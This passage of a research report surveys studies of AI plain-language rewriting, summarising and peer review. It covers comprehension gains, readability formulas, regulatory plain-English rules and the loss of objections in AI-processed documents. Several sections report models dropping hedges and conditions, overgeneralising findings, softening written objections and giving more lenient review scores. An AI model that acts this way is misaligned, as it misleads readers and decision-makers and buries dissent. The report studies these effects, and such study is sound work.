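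A better reason for caution is that specialists may have little to gain from plain language. Duffy and U'Ren cite a review by the readability researcher George Klare, who concluded that knowing the subject cancels the benefit of simpler text. The results for lawyers show that simpler text can still help experts when the original is badly tangled. But for reasonably written memos between engineers, the expected improvement is small, so even a small loss of precision could outweigh it. Suppose an engineer writes that a pump has cavitation, the formation and violent collapse of vapour bubbles in the liquid. A colleague who reads that word thinks of its likely causes and knows to check the inlet pressure. If the house style changes it to "bubbles in the pump", the text is easier to read, but the colleague has to ask what the engineer meant.

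The plant's manager is a beginner on this subject and needs the definition. A missing "because" would also hurt the manager most, since the engineer can probably work out the reason and the manager can't. One reading grade for every document suits neither of them. A writer following ISO's first guideline, to identify the readers, would keep the term and define it once for the manager.

### What happened when a regulator required plain English

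Official efforts to simplify writing often fail. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (Martínez, 2024) analyses every law Congress passed between 1951 and 2022. Throughout that period, the laws contained disproportionately many complex structures compared with four other genres, despite repeated attempts at reform. Martínez also found that people wrote more convoluted prose when asked to draft official laws than when asked to draft unofficial texts about equally complex matters. They seem to treat difficult language as a mark of authority, and telling them to write clearly doesn't change that.

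The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had more leverage because companies must file documents with it. Since October 1998 it has required plain English in the cover page, summary and risk sections of a prospectus, the document in which a company offers securities to investors. The rule lists short sentences, everyday words, the active voice, tables or bullet points for complex material, no legal jargon and no multiple negatives. For other filings, such as annual reports, the SEC only encouraged the same style.

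Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald studied the effects of the SEC's plain English rule in *Regulation and Financial Disclosure* (2014). They built an index from features on the SEC's list, including sentence length, passive verbs and legal terms. After the rule, companies' writing moved in the direction the SEC wanted, even in annual reports, where plain English was optional. Enforcing a style in one type of document may therefore change how companies write others. But the index measures compliance, and the study didn't test whether investors understood the filings better. An early version of the paper linked plainer annual reports to more trading by small investors, the group the SEC most wanted to help. That could mean they understood more, or only felt more confident.

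In 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, suggested that the agency might soon use formulas such as Flesch-Kincaid and the Fog index to judge compliance with its plain-English rules. The Fog index is 0.4 times the sum of the average sentence length and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. The SEC's own plain-English handbook had already warned that no formula accounts for a document's content, and mentioned one that rated Einstein's theory of relativity at a fifth-grade level.

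Loughran and McDonald tested the Fog index in a second 2014 paper, *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, and found it a poor measure for company reports. Most of the long words in these reports are familiar to investors, such as "company", "financial" and "operations". If such words make up 5% of a report, they raise its Fog score by two grades (0.4 × 5) without making it harder to understand. A company could improve its score by replacing "operations" with a shorter, vaguer word, but investors would learn less from the report.

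They found that the size of the report's computer file was a better predictor. Companies with larger files had more volatile share prices afterwards, and analysts made larger errors in forecasting their earnings, even after accounting for company size and other differences. Complicated businesses are harder to forecast and also need longer reports, so length itself may not be the cause. But length is still an obstacle for readers. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence reported in 2017 that the median annual report had grown from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. *Read But Not Understood*, a study of home insurance policies, distinguishes between consumers who don't read a contract and those who read it without understanding it. Short sentences can help the second group, but they do little for someone put off by a 50,000-word report.

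File size would also be a bad target to enforce. Annual reports must describe a company's risks, and the easiest way to shorten a report is to describe those risks less fully. Companies that must meet a score have a reason to look for such shortcuts, which the researchers who rewrote the jury instructions did not have.

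## Do readers understand more after AI rewrites a text in plain language?

People from outside a field usually understand a specialist text better after a language model rewrites it in plain language. Gains on comprehension tests range from almost nothing to about 27 percentage points, and tend to be largest when readers understood little of the original. Readers also become more confident, sometimes without understanding more, and the rewrite can leave out qualifications that the original claim needed to be true.

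### How Google tuned a model to simplify

The largest test comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used versions of Gemini to simplify text while losing as little information as possible. One version rewrote 123 short texts, and another rated the readability of each rewrite from 1 to 10. A third checked fidelity by breaking the original into separate claims, looking for each one in the rewrite, and listing anything the rewrite added. Gemini then revised the prompt based on the scores, and the process repeated. The team stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off, and picked the final prompt by hand.

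The fidelity check gave 2 penalty points for each missing claim or lost nuance, 1 for each lost detail and 4 for each false addition. The team divided the total by ten and subtracted it from the readability rating, so one extra point of readability made up for losing five whole claims. In texts averaging 62 words, five claims could be most of the content. There is no sign that the final prompt sacrificed that much content for readability, but the scoring allowed it. Any organisation that tunes a house tool on a combined score also sets how much lost meaning a gain in readability can offset, perhaps without noticing.

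### What 4,563 readers got right

Guidroz and colleagues then tested the prompt on 31 new excerpts from six subject areas. Each excerpt came with two multiple-choice questions with five options each. The team randomly assigned people to six conditions. In three, people could see the original, the simplified version or both while they answered. In the other three, they read the same material but could not look back at it.

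When readers could see the text, their accuracy was 44.3% with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version. Guessing would get 20%, so if people either knew an answer or guessed, the share of answers they knew rose from about 30% to 35%. Taking the text away lowered accuracy by up to 9 points for both versions, but accuracy was still about 4 points higher with the simplified one.

Most of this gain came from articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points. The implied average gain across the other five subjects was a little under 2 points.

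| Subject | Change in accuracy | Did confidence rise significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles (PubMed) | +14.6 points | Yes |
| Finance | +5.5 points | Yes |
| Aerospace and computer science | +3.8 points | No, though it rose slightly |
| Law | +3.5 points | Yes |
| Biology | No gain reported | Yes |
| Literature and philosophy | No gain reported | Yes |

Guidroz and colleagues call the gains in finance, law and aerospace significant, but chance could probably explain the smaller gains. Each subject had only about 800 readers spread over six conditions, and even the PubMed estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

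Simplification helped most on questions that few people could answer from the original. The biggest improvement, 38 points, was on a passage about a disease that combines scarring of the lungs with emphysema. The rewrite explains "fibrosis" as scarring and emphysema as damage to the air sacs, and ends by stating plainly that the lungs can't exchange gases properly.

The same rewrite also contains a mistake. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors are identifying it more often, but the rewrite calls it a condition "that's becoming more common", which may be false. The question for this passage was about what happens to the lungs, so readers could answer it correctly and still be misinformed about whether the disease is becoming more common. A comprehension test covers only the points its designers thought to ask about. On some other questions, people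 did worse with the simplified text, and the team could not tell whether the cause was chance or distortion.

Guidroz and colleagues have in mind a reader who highlights a hard passage on a web page and gets a simpler version, with the original still there, whereas a compulsory house-style tool replaces the original before anyone reads it. The team also screened out anyone educated in the subject of the texts, because an earlier pilot suggested that such people answer from what they already know. The results therefore don't carry over to colleagues writing for colleagues, such as an engineer sending a memo to another engineer. They fit a water company's letters to its customers much better.

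### Surer without understanding more

On a five-point scale, simplification raised readers' confidence in their answers by 0.24 and their ratings of how easy the task was by 0.33. The extra confidence was at least partly justified in subjects where accuracy also rose, but not in biology and literature, where readers still became significantly more confident. If the other four subjects gained as much as reported, the overall average implies that accuracy in these two fell by roughly 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension.

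Plant managers will call the engineer if they know they can't follow a memo, but they have no reason to if they feel sure they understood it.

Many studies of AI simplification measure only whether readers feel they understand the text. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, showed 1,000 Korean adults material about software that treats insomnia or nicotine dependence. In the insomnia experiment, people rated their own understanding on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rose from 1.29 to 1.61 among those who read GPT-4o's version, but only from 1.34 to 1.38 among those who read the manufacturer's. The study did not test participants' knowledge. The AI version also had clearer paragraphs and emphasised key points, while the original was plain text, so some of the effect may come from the layout. *Large language models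 for simplifying radiology reports*, a February 2026 review of 38 studies, likewise used ratings and readability scores as its main outcomes.

Readability formulas don't reliably measure even how easy a text feels to read. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared eight formulas with people's judgements of plain-language summaries. Six, including Flesch-Kincaid, had a correlation below 0.3 with those judgements.

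### AI against human writers

Guidroz and colleagues compared the AI's text with a difficult original. Comparing it with a careful human rewrite gives a less flattering result.

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had a human-written plain-language summary. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, some with instructions to prioritize a quality such as simplicity or coherence. Then 150 online workers without medical training rated the summaries and answered three questions about each one they read.

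The AI summaries scored as significantly easier than the human ones on three readability formulas, and readers rated the two kinds about equally. But readers answered comprehension questions more accurately after reading the human summaries. An organisation that judged its tool by reading grade would have preferred the AI summaries, and one that surveyed its readers would have seen no difference. Only a comprehension test would have revealed the problem. The AI summaries written under an instruction to put simplicity first got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

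Guo and colleagues could not identify what made the human summaries better. One clue is that readers understood more when they thought a summary was faithful to the original and gave them the background they needed. A model that focuses on shortening sentences may not add the definitions and examples that supply this background. The human summaries were also the shortest, which may have helped.

These two results are compatible because they answer different questions. The comparison with human writers matters to a ministry whose content designers already rewrite its web pages, since readers could understand less if a model replaced those designers. A department that publishes its reports unedited would probably gain from using a model.

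GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one has done better under more favourable conditions. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For three other abstracts, each person first asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on that conversation. People understood these summaries better than the expert ones. However, everyone read the expert summaries first, and they had discussed the research with the chatbot before reading its summaries. The conversation may have helped them more than the summaries did. A house tool produces one text for everybody and doesn't ask readers what they want to know. Chan and colleagues also warn that tailoring summaries to readers can introduce false statements and reinforce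 readers' biases.

Official bodies have been quick to count users' preference for a text as success. The OECD's *Text Simplification for Citizens with GenAI* describes a project to rewrite pages of Italy's social security website, which serves 45 million people, and reports that users preferred the AI's versions to human experts' versions. Given what Guo and colleagues found, that preference is weak evidence that users understood the pages better.

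### Medical reports and government letters

Randomised trials of documents that people actually receive have found larger gains in understanding than Google found for most of its texts. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) recruited 576 patients without medical training at a German hospital. Each read one of five medical documents, either the doctor's original or a version ChatGPT had simplified for a reading age of about 11 to 12. Patients answered 82.2% of questions correctly with the simplified documents and 62.2% with the originals.

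Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, ran a similar trial online with 803 people and one brain scan report. Scores rose only from 5.61 to 5.78 out of 7. The table gives the share of correct answers in both trials.

| Document | Original | AI version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary (Stephan and colleagues) | 61.8% | 88.7% | 26.9 |
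| MRI report (Stephan and colleagues) | 53.7% | 80.3% | 26.6 |
| CT report (Stephan and colleagues) | 68.8% | 87.9% | 19.1 |
| Surgical report (Stephan and colleagues) | 75.2% | 92.9% | 17.7 |
| Pathology report (Stephan and colleagues) | 51.3% | 61.2% | 9.9 (not significant) |
| Brain MRI report (Alarifi and colleagues) | 80% | 83% | 2 to 3 |

Alarifi and colleagues' readers had little to gain from the rewrite because they already understood most of the original. About four in five had a university degree. The pathology report is the exception to the pattern, because readers found the original very hard and the rewrite helped only a little, if at all. Stephan and colleagues suggest that its abstract diagnostic categories are difficult to put into everyday language. If so, the concepts were an obstacle as well as the wording.

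Stephan and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify each document ten times, compared every version with a checklist of the original's findings, and gave patients one that they had confirmed was complete. They found no lost information in any of the 50 versions, although independent medical experts did not check every output. An organisation that publishes the model's output without checking it can't assume the same results.

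A readability score can mislead people choosing a tool to simplify texts. In *Clearer Governmental Communication*, Beks van Raaij, Podoynitsyna and Kolkman (2024) simplified six difficult letters from Dutch public bodies using three tools: a simple program that swapped jargon for definitions, an older language model called RoBERTa, and ChatGPT. RoBERTa's letters got the best scores on LiNT, a Dutch readability measure, but a legal expert and a linguist rejected them because they had lost their meaning. For example, RoBERTa had changed "decision" to "response". Dutch law lets people lodge a formal objection to an official decision, so a letter that calls it a response could leave readers unaware of that right.

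Beks van Raaij and colleagues tested letters simplified by ChatGPT on 72 members of the public, who each read three letters, some original and some simplified. With the simplified letters, correct answers about meaning rose by more than 20%, and correct answers about what to do next rose by 19%. Experts had approved the simplified letters before this test, although four of the six scored worse than the originals on the readability tool LiNT. ChatGPT lost less information when asked to make a letter comprehensible than when asked to simplify it. It did best when it first listed the letter's points as bullets and then turned the list into easy prose.

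### Conditions, hedges, scope and exceptions

Suppose an engineer writes, "Tests suggest that pump four is safe below 60% load until the March inspection, except during a flood." A tool rewrites this as "Pump four is safe." The rewrite drops the hedge ("tests suggest"), the load limit, the time limit and the flood exception. Readers could correctly answer a question about whether the pump is safe and still run it at full load.

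*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured this kind of loss in 4,900 summaries by ten models. It counted a claim as general if it dropped the quantity (as when "most patients" becomes "patients"), put a finding in the present tense, or recommended an action. Such claims appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, and 89 of Llama 3.3's. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals on this measure.

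One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

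Some cases are less serious. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted a summary that said coffee "does not" increase a heart irregularity where the original said "did not", a change many editors would make themselves. They didn't judge whether other evidence justified each broader claim, so their figures overstate the number of harmful errors. But when human experts summarized full articles for a medical journal's digest, their summaries made general claims about as often as the articles did. The odds of a general claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by three of the models as in the experts' summaries.

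Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a general claim. The number of medical abstracts that DeepSeek summarised with such a claim rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its number fell from 31 to 24. A house tool's standing instruction to "preserve the meaning" therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate rewrite. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked better. The odds were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7.

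A tool that rewrites a memo at full length should lose less than these models did, because a summary has to drop something. It can still lose a good deal if its instructions require it. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes an entry in a contest to simplify scientific text. The entry's prompt tells the model to keep the same meaning but also to delete confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data. Suppose a sentence reads, "The drug reduced mortality (RR 0.80, 95% CI 0.62 to 1.03)." The 0.80 means a fifth fewer deaths, but the range includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the drug may do nothing. With the interval deleted, the reader learns only that the drug reduced deaths.

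The prompt also replaces "adverse events" with "side effects". An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it, whereas a side effect is caused by the drug. Whoever wrote the prompt probably saw this as swapping jargon for common words. A house style's list of approved terms could contain many such swaps, and a compulsory tool would make them in every document.

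Simplified text can also be meaningless. In *SimplifyMyText*, Färber, Aghdam and colleagues (2025) illustrate their plain-language tool with a famous paper on image recognition. The paper's program had "top-1 and top-5 error rates" of 37.5% and 17.0%, meaning that its first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time and the right answer was missing from its best five guesses 17% of the time. The simplified version garbles both rates, turning the one for first guesses into "37.5% of the top time". The team evaluated the tool with readability formulas and measures of word overlap, which can't detect that such a phrase has no meaning.

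In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), however, biomedical experts gave models good marks for accuracy and completeness in replacing difficult terms. The task left the rest of each sentence unchanged, so the models had fewer chances to omit a condition.

Language models may already be removing caution from published writing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. But researchers competing for places at the same conferences may also have grown bolder without any influence from the models. They could also restore any hedge they wanted to keep, whereas an official required to use an AI tool could do so only if the approval step allowed it.

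Expert reviewers may also miss the loss. *Generics in science communication* (2026) describes a mismatch in how lay people, scientists and models interpret such broad statements. A specialist who approves "the treatment is effective" may have in mind the usual limits, which the public has no way of knowing.

### Readers who already know the subject

Evidence on readers who already know a subject is limited. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), people least familiar with a topic rated the simplest AI summaries much easier to understand than the most complex ones, while people who knew the topic well rated them no easier. These ratings are not a test of comprehension, but they agree with the older finding that knowing a subject reduces the benefit of simpler text.

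One study did test readers with some training. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, published in September 2026, compared a conventional hospital discharge letter with an accessible one written by GPT-4. Among 341 adults from the general public, the median comprehension score was 4 with the AI letter and 2 with the conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3, so the students seem to have benefited from clearer writing too. But the researchers assigned the letters according to whether a person's age was odd or even, which is weaker than randomisation. The questions also covered what a patient needs to know, such as the diagnosis and follow-up, and a doctor taking over the patient's care might need details that an accessible letter omits.

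Telling the tool who the readers are may not protect those details. Färber and colleagues' system has separate settings for scientists and the general public, but with GPT-4o the two settings produced text at nearly the same reading grade, 6.3 for scientists and 6.2 for the public.

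## What happens to objections and minority views when an institution's documents pass through AI?

Objections and minority views tend to weaken when a model writes an assessment from scratch or condenses what many people said. In a test on US regulations, models opposed proposals outright about a sixth as often as human commenters did. AI summaries of public opinion also cover minority views slightly less well than majority ones. There is less evidence on editing an objection that someone has already written, which is mostly what a house-style tool does. The best trial of light AI help, at a scientific conference, found almost no change in people's verdicts, though it could have missed a modest one.

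### Uniform prose at the World Bank, 1946 to 2012

Institutions could write disagreement out of their documents long before language models existed. Moretti and Pestre (2015), in *Bankspeak*, counted words in the World Bank's annual reports from 1946 to 2012. They found "agree" 88 times and "agreement" 1,773 times, but "disagreement" only twice and the verb "disagree" never. The absence of "disagree" surprised them so much that three people checked it on four occasions.

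They also counted nouns made from verbs, such as "cooperation" from "cooperate". These make up about 1.3% of words in academic prose, but nearly 3% in the Bank's early reports and about 4% between 1980 and 2005. Such nouns hide who acted and when. If a report says "non-approval of the pump" instead of "the engineer refused to approve the pump", the manager doesn't know whom to call. Business Standard reports that adverbs of time, such as "now" and "recently", also fell by more than half. In 1958 the Bank described the Congo's river ports, railways and farm roads, while in 2008 it described supporting countries through "innovative platforms for an enlightened dialogue".

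The counts measure what the Bank published, which may differ a good deal from what its staff thought. An annual report presents an organisation to its funders and the public, and few organisations would describe their internal disagreements in one. Many of the 1,773 "agreements" are probably contracts with borrowing countries, which aren't evidence of shared opinion.

Moretti and Pestre argue that the grammar of World Bank reports makes each policy look like the only possible one. But by their own account, the Bank moved from financing dams and railways to demanding smaller states in the 1980s, then to promoting "governance" in the 1990s. Uniform prose did not stop the Bank from changing its mind, but it left readers with little idea of which alternatives the Bank had considered or who had argued for them.

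Those arguments presumably took place in meetings and in internal memos, which a compulsory AI tool would change more than it changes public reports.

### How an objection gets lost

Some objections are never written down. In 2000 Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term "organisational silence" for the widespread withholding of concerns by employees. They argued that it develops when staff come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, and that managers who fear criticism encourage that belief. Their paper was theoretical, but when they and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, 85% recalled feeling unable at least once to raise an important concern with a boss.

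An AI rewriting step might affect whether people write objections in the first place. An engineer may conclude that refusing is pointless if the tool keeps rewriting refusals as "some reliability considerations remain". But someone who stays quiet for fear of sounding rude, or of making mistakes in a second language, may find it easier to object with the tool's help. Detecting either effect would take a study that followed staff before and after the tool arrived and asked them about concerns they had kept to themselves.

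Other objections are written down and then lost, and AI can cause this directly. It can soften them while editing, as GPT-5 mini did with one student's objections to self-driving cars. It can write the assessment in place of the person who would have objected. It can also leave objections out when summarising a hundred documents for a manager who will read only the summary.

Softening an objection matters even when a careful reader can still tell that the author objects. Ramsoomair (2025) argues in *Pressing Matters* that AI removes "epistemic friction", the philosopher José Medina's term for the productive tension between conflicting viewpoints. When people misunderstand or annoy each other, they have to stop and explain themselves, and may discover what their shared view leaves out. Ramsoomair presents no data, but the argument fits the finding that AI help makes writers seem less angry,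 since anger is one sign that an objection is serious.

### Peer reviews that a model wrote

Scientific peer review is a good place to look for lost objections, because its purpose is to collect them. Before a conference accepts a paper, several researchers read it, list its strengths and weaknesses, and score it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes all its reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers from ICLR 2026. Each paper had one review that a detector had classified as fully human and one classified as fully AI-generated.

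The AI-written reviews gave higher scores than the human ones, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 in the paper's results section. That gap of 0.30 points, or about 7%, is much smaller than the full point stated in the abstract.

Human and AI-written reviews also differed in what they judged. Human reviewers praised a paper's clarity in 17% of reviews, and AI-written reviews did so about a third less often. Human reviewers were also 58% more likely to criticise a lack of clarity and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI-written reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to comment on whether a method would work at larger scale. Reviewers can raise those last two points about almost any paper, but an objection that a paper is confusing or unimportant depends on a reader's reaction to it.

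Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but not errors by the detector or differences between reviewers who did and did not use AI.

The labels come from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that the detector never labeled a fully human review as fully AI-generated when the company ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, also found that Pangram flagged none of the fully human reviews they tested. But when a model had only polished a human review, Pangram classified it as AI-generated 3.1% of the time. They conclude that Pangram's 21% estimate may be too high.

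This error is probably too small to explain the results. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, another 39% of the ICLR reviews had some AI editing. If Pangram misclassified 3.1% of those, about 900 of the 15,899 reviews in the AI group (6%) were human judgements in AI-polished prose. Including them would make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap would be slightly larger than measured. The error could be larger, because Saha and colleagues found that Pangram flagged polished reviews more often when the request did not tell the model to preserve the content. Such requests could also lead the model to add points the reviewer never made.

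Self-selection is the more serious problem. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it, although Emi notes that handing over the whole review could breach its code of ethics. Abdulhai and colleagues say instead that the conference prohibited AI-generated reviews, and they treat the results as showing what happens when careful professionals use AI. But reviewers who handed over the whole review may have been more rushed, less expert or more generous than the rest, and any of these could change the scores. Emi found that scores rose with the amount of AI in a review and infers that reviewers were handing over their judgement as well as their wording. The same pattern would appear if lenient or hurried reviewers used more AI.

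### A trial that assigned the AI policy at random

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used random assignment to address self-selection at another machine learning conference, ICML 2026. One policy banned reviewers from using AI. The other let them use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the ban.

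Papers under the ban scored 3.31 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, and the others scored 3.32. The conference accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second. There were only two clear differences. Where the rules allowed AI, reviews were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers overseeing them rated them slightly higher. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores differed by 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

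This trial is the closest evidence to a house-style tool that edits what staff have written, and its result is reassuring. But the two groups differed less in their use of AI than the policies suggest. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classified 48% as human-written among reviewers assigned to the ban and 35% among the others, so the policy changed roughly 13% of reviews. If AI-written reviews really do score 0.30 points higher, switching 13% of reviews from human-written to AI-written would raise the average by only 0.04, which is within the trial's margin of error. The trial therefore cannot rule out the gap at ICLR.

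It also shows how hard it is to limit a tool to polishing. In a survey after the conference, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted using AI in at least one way that the policy prohibited. Many blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. An organisation that requires its staff to use a tool for wording should expect some of them to use it for the assessment too.

### Fewer different objections

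Kim and colleagues measured average scores, which can stay the same while reviewers stop disagreeing with each other. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, looked for this loss of disagreement and found that it was small in real ICLR reviews. The average cosine similarity between AI-written reviews of different papers was 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews, many of which also had some AI help.

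The difference was much larger when Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 of the papers with no human involvement. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. Two AI systems' scores agreed fairly well with each other (a correlation of 0.49) but hardly at all with human scores (0.15). One system used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no similar phrase appeared in even 1% of the human reviews. Conferences ask several people to review a paper because they notice different faults, so a second review that repeats the first adds little.

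Models also avoid extreme verdicts. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR papers. The models used a narrower part of the rating scale, and none reproduced the difference in human ratings between ordinary accepted papers and those the conference chose for talks.

Baumann and colleagues also point out that human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks, because the people making the decisions had read the human reviews. The human average also usually pooled more opinions, since papers had about four reviews each and most were not AI-generated.

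### Opposition to government rules

US federal agencies must publish most proposed regulations, invite anyone to comment, and respond to significant comments. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments from 44 agencies. They then had five models comment on proposals from 558 rulemakings and compared the models' claims with the claims people had made. The table shows the share of claims of each type. The AI figures come mostly from GPT-5 mini.

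| Type of claim | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Asks for changes to it | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Argues about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argues from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argues from personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Part of the gap comes from the study's design, because Spangher and colleagues asked how a proposed rule should change, which invites amendments. The human commenters are also unusual, because people with no objection to a rule rarely write in. Someone who used a model to write a real comment would probably tell it which side to take, and models given a position tend to argue it firmly. The result applies better to an official who asks a model what might be wrong with a draft policy. That official would get a long list of improvements and little warning that the policy should not go ahead.

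Most of the models agreed least with labour unions. When GPT-5 mini and a real commenter addressed the same issue, they agreed 65% of the time if the commenter was a government body and 48% if it was a union. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with most groups, but the models agreed with them even less. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concern safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Telling the models to speak as a particular group, including labour advocates, did not close the gap. At the water plant, an assessment written by a model might therefore leave out the objection that maintenance staff would raise.

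### Sorting and summarising what people said

Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments. The people commenting can't choose who or what sorts their comments.

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, tested four models on 1,260 comments about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, the US government's food assistance. The models labelled each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and gave its main argument. When they could choose their own labels, they produced between 137 and 237 themes on average. When they had to use 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up, they produced 15 or 16.

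Many of the original labels were synonyms, so the number of arguments fell by less than those figures suggest. People created the categories, and officials sorting by hand would have merged comments too. But the models were poor at using the categories. Their choice of theme matched a human's between 41% and 70% of the time, depending on the model, although they identified support or opposition correctly more than 90% of the time. All four models chose the same category for only 30% of comments.

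One convenience store worker objected that requiring stores to display a minimum number of units would make perishable food spoil. The models variously labelled the comment as burden on small shops, inventory waste or impact on small businesses. A policymaker who reads that 200 comments mentioned the impact on small businesses learns that the worker is opposed, but not that a rule meant to put fresh food on the shelves could cause that food to spoil. An agency that checked only whether its tool had counted supporters and opponents correctly would not notice that this reason was missing.

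*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a direct test of how well AI summaries represent minority views. The researchers had 18 models summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing their lives. They had also asked each person whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. A model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

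Summaries represented people who said they held minority views less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used embeddings to find unusual opinions, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance and group size don't explain the result. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were about 0.07 apart in overall quality. The scoring model is imprecise, since its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings.

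The two methods identified almost entirely different people. Many who felt they were in a minority held common views but expressed them hesitantly. One, for example, wanted more data before judging tariffs. People whose opinions were unusual often didn't know they were, like the person who thought tariffs would help restart conversations about race. A summary can therefore neglect people either because they sound unsure or because few others agree with them.

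Any short summary of 1,000 opinions will give more space to common ones, and the study has no human summaries for comparison. A proportional summary may be fair when each opinion counts as a vote, but it is dangerous when one person knows something the others don't. If 39 memos describe a water plant as sound and one engineer reports a failing pump, a summary that gives the engineer's report a fortieth of the space reflects the balance of opinion but underplays the most important information.

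None of these studies covers the minutes of internal meetings, where people know each other and a dissenter may speak only once. The UK government reported in May 2025 that its Consult tool had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into nearly the same themes that officials found. This agreement is useful, but a tool could achieve it and still miss a point that only three people made.

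### AI drafting in governments and parliaments

Governments have begun to use AI to write documents that people may object to, such as laws and regulations. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help write and revise its laws, and expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Abdulhai and colleagues cite AI-generated speeches in the UK parliament as another example, though the September 2025 news report they rely on describes accusations that Labour MPs used AI.

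None of these accounts measures whether fewer objections now reach decision-makers. The evidence from peer review and public comments gives some reason to expect fewer, since a model asked for a regulation or a speech writes most of the content itself. Officials often find the problems in a rule while drafting it, because they have to decide whom it covers and what happens in awkward cases. When an official receives a complete draft, those questions already seem settled, which puts the official in much the same position as the writers who judged an assistant's sentences instead of thinking of their own.

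Researchers could test how AI drafting affects objections by randomly choosing which teams start from a model's draft and counting the problems each team raises before approval. For regulations, they could also compare the drafts with the public comments that followed, to see which objections the drafters had missed. Outsiders could not do the same for intelligence assessments, where a lost dissent might matter most, because governments normally keep the drafts and final versions secret.

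## When does a shared drafting tool make a group's judgement worse?

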